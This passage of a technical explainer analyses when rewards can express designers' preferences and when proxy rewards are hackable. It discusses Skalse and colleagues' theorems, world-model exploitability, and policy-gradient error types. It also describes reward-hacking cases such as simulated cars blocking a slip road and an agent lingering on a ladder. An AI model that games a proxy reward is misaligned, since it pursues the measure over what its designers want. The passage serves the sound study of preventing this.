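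The comparison covers only stationary policies. If agents may use memory, a reward machine can separate policies with the same visit counts, which no ordering based on visit counts can do. Subramani and colleagues do not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, but they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Designers should therefore choose the simplest formalism that produces the ordering they want.

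### Whether these failures count against reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The orderings above look like counterexamples, but Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that each of them breaks a reasonable assumption about goals.

They describe a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories, and they compare policies only through the histories they produce. A Markov reward can express the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

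1. **Completeness:** of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same C in the same proportion does not change how they compare.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal $\gamma$-indifference:** putting the same step $t$ before two continuations multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1.

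The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They guarantee a utility $u$ for each history such that the preference follows expected utility. A reward on histories then always exists, because the designer can pay the increase in $u$ at each step. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. With $t \cdot A$ for step $t$ followed by A, it requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

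The five axioms allow the discount factor $\gamma(t)$ to vary from step to step, so a preference can satisfy all of them and still have no Markov reward with the designer's fixed discount factor.

The examples violate different parts of this framework. A preference between policies that differ only in unreached states violates the assumption that only histories matter. The same-action task violates the fifth axiom. The designer wants the action in the second state to match the action in the first, so the preference between the two continuations reverses with the first action. The axiom allows a first step only to weaken or remove a preference. Bowling and colleagues consider only one of the two first steps, which is not enough for a contradiction. They point to follow-up work by Abel and colleagues that resolves the example by constructing a richer state.

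As an earlier section explained, ranking a coin flip between two options above both of them breaks the independence axiom. Under that axiom, replacing the worse option with the better one can't make the coin flip worse, so getting the better option for certain must be at least as good as the coin flip. In Bowling and colleagues' example of the axiom, if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

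However, some reasonable goals violate independence. Suppose that the guard robot should inspect the north gate as often as possible, subject to at least 0.5 discounted inspections of the south gate. The random patrol is better than "north only" because only the random patrol meets the requirement. If we mix each equally with "south only", both mixtures meet the requirement. The order then reverses, because the mixture with "north only" has 1 north inspection and the other has 0.5. Bowling and colleagues show a similar reversal in a small environment, and conclude that such constrained goals do not always fit their account of goals.

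Bowling and colleagues also discuss a designer who penalises the variance of the return. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. This makes the right policy best, but the full preference also breaks independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, a guaranteed 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed 1 scores 1, but a fair coin flip between them scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, below both.

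Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break the axioms are reasonable. They suggest that if independence and continuity are sound requirements, formalisms more expressive than rewards on histories may offer little benefit.

One reason to accept independence is that breaking it can make the agent want to change its plan. A designer who ranks the coin flip above both its parts will want the agent to flip again as soon as the coin lands. Rodriguez-Soto gives a similar case with two rewards and a rule that compares each total with a target. The first action is forced and gives (1, 0), and the second gives either (2, 20) or (3, 1). If totals are counted from the start, (2, 20) is the better choice, with a score of −0.5 against −1. If they are counted only from the second state, (3, 1) is better, with −1 against −1.5. A designer who uses such a rule has to decide from which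 point the agent should judge its plan.

A Markov reward can sometimes put a finite list of policies in the right order even when the rule behind that order violates the axioms. The axioms apply to every possible mixture of histories, but a list constrains only a few of them. For example, the tie-breaking rule above violates continuity, but a Markov reward still put the four listed policies in the right order.

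### Best policies without a reward

An agent can sometimes optimise a preference that no reward can express. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) study preferences over distributions of runs of a fixed finite length. They call a policy optimal only if it is best from every history that can occur in the environment.

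A complete and transitive preference does not guarantee a policy that remains best after every history. In one counterexample, an agent prefers to avoid a certain action when it plans from the start, but prefers to take it after one particular history. The plan that is best at the start is therefore no longer best once that history has occurred.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the preference is also consistent. A preference is consistent if, whenever B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same C in the same proportion keeps B's mixture at least as good as A's. Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie.

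One example is a designer who considers any chance of a disaster unacceptable. The designer ranks every safe policy above every risky one, and compares safe policies by expected utility and risky ones by the chance of disaster. If two safe policies are each mixed with the same risky one in the same proportion, the mixtures have the same chance of disaster, so they tie even if the designer prefers one of the safe policies. This breaks independence but not consistency. No reward function, even one defined on histories, expresses this preference over all distributions, but an optimal policy still exists.

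Consistency doesn't help a designer who wants a coin flip ranked above both its parts, because the same mixing argument applies.

A designer who knows a deterministic optimal policy can still make it earn the most reward by penalizing departures from it, though the penalty may have to depend on the history. But no reward can reproduce the designer's preferences among all the other policies, and those preferences matter when training stops short of the optimum.

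The designer can find an optimal policy without a reward by working backwards from the end of the run and choosing, at each history, an action that leads to the most preferred distribution of runs. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy is optimal if changing its action at any single history would not improve it. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. But if the preference depends only on how often the agent visits each state and action, weighted by time, and the environment is Markov, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time.

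## What the results imply for specifying rewards

A reward function can put every listed policy in the right order and still lead an agent to a policy the designer never considered. Suppose the designer of the two-state environment wants $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11}$ and uses the table $R(0,0) = 0$, $R(0,1) = 3$, $R(1,0) = 2$, $R(1,1) = 2$. The three returns are 1, 2 and 4.5, as required. But $\pi_{10}$, which is not on the list, earns 5, so an agent that maximises return learns to switch state at every step.

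Another table, with a reward of 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 0 in either state, avoids this. The listed policies then have returns of −2, 0 and 2, and $\pi_{10}$ has a return of only 0. The linear programme would have found this table, because no other table within the bounds has such large gaps between the returns of the three listed policies. It would have avoided the problem partly by luck, since nothing in the programme keeps the return of $\pi_{10}$ low.

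With other orders, the designer cannot avoid the problem. Rearranging the equation for the four returns gives

$$J(\pi_{10}) - J(\pi_{11}) = 2\,\bigl(J(\pi_{00}) - J(\pi_{01})\bigr) + \bigl(J(\pi_{11}) - J(\pi_{01})\bigr).$$

If the designer wants $\pi_{01} < \pi_{00} < \pi_{11}$, both terms on the right must be positive, so every reward function that realises this order makes $\pi_{10}$ the best policy.

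### Hackable pairs of rewards

We can describe the problem with two reward functions. The true reward ranks all policies as the designer would, and the proxy is the reward that the agent optimises. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

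Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, even if some policies tie under one reward function and not under the other. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the same definition for training language models with several rewards.

Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment is 1 for each use of action 1. The returns of $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{11}$ are then 0, 1 and 2. The proxy table 0, 3, 2, 2 puts these three policies in the same order, so the two rewards are unhackable on them. On all four deterministic policies the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks $\pi_{10}$ above $\pi_{11}$ and the true reward ranks it below.

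The cleaning robot example shows how hard it is to judge a proxy just by looking at it. The rewards below are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order. The first four rows come from Skalse and colleagues.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A pair ranked in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | |
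| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only |
| 1, 1.5, 0.8 | 1, 1.5, 0 | yes | Bedroom only; attic and kitchen |

The proxy 1, 1, 0 leaves out the kitchen. If it ranks one cleaning plan above another, their proxy returns differ by at least 1. Counting the kitchen adds at most 1 to the lower-ranked plan's return, so the plans can tie under the true reward, but their order can't reverse. The proxy 1, 0, 0 leaves out two rooms that are together worth more than the attic, so it can rank a plan that cleans only the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms and has a higher true return.

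If a proxy has the right reward for every room it includes, leaving out the other rooms is harmless only when their total value is no greater than the smallest positive gap between two plans under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it is enough for the omitted details together to matter less than any single detail that remains, but the last row is a counterexample. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms but more than the difference between them, so omitting it can reverse a close comparison.

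### Unhackable proxies on a finite list

Some unhackable pairs of reward functions are uninteresting. Two reward functions are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it ranks them all equally. An equivalent proxy is as hard to specify as the true order, and a trivial one gives the agent nothing to learn.

In these terms, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, on any finite set of policies whose visit-count vectors do not all lie on one line. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues omits the condition about the line, which the guard robot example showed to be necessary. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same correction and proves that when the vectors do all lie on one line, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions is hackable.

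Recall that the proof gradually changes the reward table $R$ into $-R$ and stops at the first new tie, before any strict preference has reversed. (If $R$ already has ties, a small change that breaks one of them is enough.)

The path can avoid the trivial tables, which give every policy the same return, if they have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all tables. Similarly, a path in ordinary space can go around a line but not a plane. A trivial table must be perpendicular to every difference between the policies' visit-count vectors. Three policies whose vectors are not collinear give two independent differences, which is enough, but a collinear set gives only one. The original proof omits this exception because it counts the dimensions of the tables that give every policy a return of zero, whereas a trivial table can give them all any constant return.

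This partner may differ very little from the original. For example, with the four deterministic policies, one partner of the reward table 0, 3, 2, 2 is its simplification 0, 3, 2, 1, which leaves five of the six pairwise comparisons between policies unchanged.

Skalse later concluded that the finite result is unlikely to help much in practice, because the partner is essentially the original reward with a small perturbation. The construction also starts from the true reward, and a designer who could write that down would not need a proxy.

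### Why randomised policies remove the exception

The tables 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0, 3, 2, 1 are unhackable on the four deterministic policies. Adding one randomised policy, "stay with probability ¼", makes the pair hackable. This policy has visit counts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, so it scores 4.25 under the first table and 4 under the second. $\pi_{11}$ scores 4.5 and 3, so the two tables rank these policies in opposite orders.

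Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on it only if they are equivalent. An open set contains, around each of its policies, all the policies with slightly different action probabilities. The theorem holds for any transition rule, provided the agent can reach every state.

The reason is that small changes in the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction within their flat space. Take the parts of the two reward tables that lie along this space, and scale them to length one. Call the results $r_1$ and $r_2$. If they differ, let $v = r_1 - r_2$. Then

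$$r_1 \cdot v = 1 - r_1 \cdot r_2 > 0, \qquad r_2 \cdot v = r_1 \cdot r_2 - 1 < 0.$$

A small step in the direction $v$ raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second, so the pair is hackable. This can be avoided only if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equal, in which case the two reward functions order all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only near-optimal policies or only near-deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. These are two natural ways to describe the policies that a good learning algorithm would produce. A near-optimal policy has a return within some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best. A near-deterministic policy in each state takes some action with probability at least $\delta$, for a fixed $\delta$ below 1.

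For some infinite sets of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward's ranking without reversing the order of any two policies. Suppose a set consists of a policy A and all the coin-flip mixtures of B and C, and the true reward ranks A first, B second and C third. A proxy that ranks B and C equal, below A, also ranks all their mixtures equal, so it never puts a worse policy above a better one.

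### How strong a conclusion this supports

Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to rewards for narrow tasks. A designer may want a reward for washing dishes that leaves out everything else people care about. If we treat this reward as a proxy for those broader values, the two are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk hacking, and that encoding those values may be intractable. They describe learned rewards as "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards only to learn a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

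The theorem supports "almost certainly hackable", but "cannot be safely optimized" needs further assumptions. For example, the tables 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0, 3, 2, 1 are hackable on randomised policies, yet $\pi_{10}$ is the best policy under both, so an agent that finds the optimum of one also finds the optimum of the other.

The theorem also doesn't measure the size of the disagreement. If every entry of the proxy is within $\eta$ of the true reward, each policy's two returns differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the true return of the proxy's best policy is at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. For $\eta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.04 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 2 when it is 0.99, so a small error in the proxy is weaker assurance of a small loss over long horizons.

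Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return counts as evidence of hackability, even though an agent that optimises the proxy will probably never find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more worried about simple policies of this kind, because an agent may find them early in training, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as it optimises further.

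Hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. A 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. A designer cannot show that a proxy is safe from its order of policies alone, unless that order exactly matches the true one. Otherwise, the designer must argue from how large the errors are or which policies the agent will reach.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the first kind of argument to errors in the transition probabilities. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable. The proof needs a new method because returns are not linear in the transition probabilities. It compares the slopes of the two returns as the action probabilities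 change, and shows that some small change must raise one return and lower the other.

However, the paper also gives a condition that limits the size of the reversals. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the two models can differ in the probability they assign to any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta},$$

then no two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one direction under the first model and by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other direction under the second. With $\delta = 0.001$, this limits reversals to about 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, where returns range from 0 to 10. At 0.99, where they range from 0 to 100, the limit is about 10.

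### Which ranking errors do harm

How an agent learns also affects which errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step to raise expected reward. The paper classifies errors in a proxy as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the true reward during training.

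In the simplest case they analyse, the policy keeps a score for each possible answer and gives answers with higher scores a higher probability. The score of an answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An error on a very unlikely answer has almost no effect, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. An error on a bad answer is usually benign as long as its proxy reward stays below the initial average, because the answer then doesn't gain probability.

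An error in a proxy reward can help training. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.5 and a bad one with probability 0.49. Their true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the average is 0.31. The mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.29 = 0.145$, about 21 times as fast as the excellent answer's. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01, and only the excellent answer's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so a proxy that gives them too little reward can lead to a high true reward sooner than the true reward itself.

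Shang and colleagues prove their results assuming exact gradients, a simple class of policies and a single input. They also tested the idea on reward models, which are proxies learned from human preferences. A reward model is usually tested by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. The researchers instead weighted each mistake by how harmful their theory predicts it to be. Across three families of models, the weighted scores typically correlated better with a language model's performance after training, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is therefore a poor measure of a proxy's quality, and the same proxy can work well from one starting policy and badly from another.

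A single error can also be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that reward a step towards a goal as if it were a goal in itself. Their example has three states:

- a common state with reward 0, which the agent can leave only with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step;
- a stepping stone with reward −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
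- the goal, with a large reward $M$, which always leads back to the common state.

A policy's score here is its average reward per step. Suppose $M = 20$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the stepping stone and stay there | −1 | 1 |

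The proxy's best policy is the worst possible policy under the true reward. An error of 2 is large compared with the differences between the policies' average rewards, even though it is small next to the goal's reward of 20.

The true order is so fragile because the visit counts of "always move on" lie almost on the line between those of the other two policies. They lie there because the policy spends about 98 per cent of its time in the common state and 1 per cent in each of the other states. If its visit counts lay exactly on that line, no reward could rank the policy first. The true reward ranks it first only because the goal's reward is so large.

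Marklund and colleagues also show how such a proxy can arise. People often choose between two courses of action by what they expect to happen later, but a common method of learning rewards assumes that they judge only the rewards already received. If people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, the method learns each state's long-term value instead of its reward. In the example, this leads to the worst outcome whenever $M$ is slightly above 1 and $\epsilon$ is small. The theorems about severe misalignment cover only this three-state environment, and the authors say their formal definition of the error is probably too restrictive for real settings. They point to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

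### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent. In their model, the designer has a true reward for each possible outcome and gives the agent a proxy, which the designer has to choose without knowing what the agent will learn about the environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

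The model has two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as one that makes a robot move at random and fall over. The second is the true reward obtained by optimising an uninformative reward with full knowledge of the environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the second to be much lower, because a capable agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

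To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\bigl(V^\dagger,\, b\bigr)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the probability that an agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, for the outcome where this is highest. The number $b$ is the second baseline plus half a standard deviation, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

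For $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is far from prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent by assuming that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. But $D$ scales with the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is much less than a full description unless hardly any outcomes are safe. The bound is therefore prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or extremely hard to bring about.

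The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but still assumes that the groups' rewards are independent of each other. Human preferences have more structure than that, so a designer may have to specify less.

The paper's other main result is more encouraging. Even if the proxy carries very little information, some choice of proxy lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out to be better than others. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them. The model also gives a designer with a list of policies a reason to repeat any check when an agent becomes more capable,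 because the agent may then be able to carry out policies it couldn't before.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct a flawed proxy reward in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its runs and those of a fixed reference policy, and use these preferences to learn a correction that they add to the proxy. When the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, they bias the correction toward lowering the worse run's reward, because reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high. They gradually relax this bias in case this assumption is wrong.

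Tests of the method used four simulated environments where optimising the proxy is known to go wrong. In one, the proxy rewards a high average speed on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learn to block the slip road so that other cars cannot join. The other three involve setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a small grid.

With the number of preferences allowed in the experiments, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including those that learned a reward from scratch. Its policies were also better than the reference policy in all four environments. After two updates, it was clearly ahead of the alternatives in three environments and matched the best of them in the traffic environment. These results are averages over only three training runs, and the preferences came from a simulation based on the true reward instead of from people.

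Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, once the learned policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on the set containing just the learned policy and the reference policy. This guarantees only that the two rewards do not rank these two policies in opposite orders. In the insulin environment, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. The repair had corrected the errors the agent had found so far, but more optimisation exposed others.

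### Checks for a designer

A designer with a known environment can apply the same idea to a list of policies:

1. Solve the linear programme for the listed policies.
2. Find the best policy under the resulting table, by planning in the full environment.
3. If that policy is acceptable in first place, go on to look at other high-scoring policies. If it is not, decide which listed policies should beat it, add those comparisons and solve again.

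For the ordering $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11}$ and the table 0, 3, 2, 2, the search finds $\pi_{10}$. If the designer decides that $\pi_{11}$ should rank above it, the programme returns the table −1, 1, −1, 1, with a smallest gap of 2. A new search then finds $\pi_{11}$, the policy the designer wants in first place.

For the order $\pi_{01} < \pi_{00} < \pi_{11}$, adding the same comparison, "$\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{10}$", makes the largest possible gap zero. The certificate gives weight 3 to "$\pi_{00}$ above $\pi_{01}$" and weight 1 to each of "$\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{00}$" and "$\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{10}$". The designer then has to accept $\pi_{10}$ in first place, give up one of these comparisons, or use a more flexible kind of objective.

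The designer can search for a best policy among deterministic policies alone, because every reward function has a deterministic policy among its best. If each unacceptable policy has to rank below some listed policy, it cannot come first again, so the procedure eventually stops, in the worst case after as many rounds as there are deterministic policies. If every policy reaches every state, the designer can save time by requiring the intended best policy to beat only its fringe, as in the test for acceptable sets. With 20 states and two actions, this adds 20 comparisons instead of about a million.

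The designer should also check policies that rank below the best one, since training may stop early. Among policies that earn at least a given return, a linear programme over visit counts can find the one that does something unwanted most often. Suppose that switching state is unwanted, but the reward table −1, 1, −1, 1 does not account for this. The best policy under this table, $\pi_{11}$, earns 2 and makes 0.5 discounted switches. Among policies that earn at least 1, the one that switches most makes 1.25 discounted switches. It always takes action 1 in state 0 and takes it with probability 0.6 in state 1. If that much switching is unacceptable, the designer can add this policy to the list too.

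When the environment is too large for exact planning, the designer can train an agent on the proxy reward and compare its behaviour with a trusted reference policy, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do. The agent may not find the best policy under the proxy reward, so this comparison can miss a problem that a stronger agent would find. The designer should repeat it with longer training, and whenever the reward or the learning algorithm changes.
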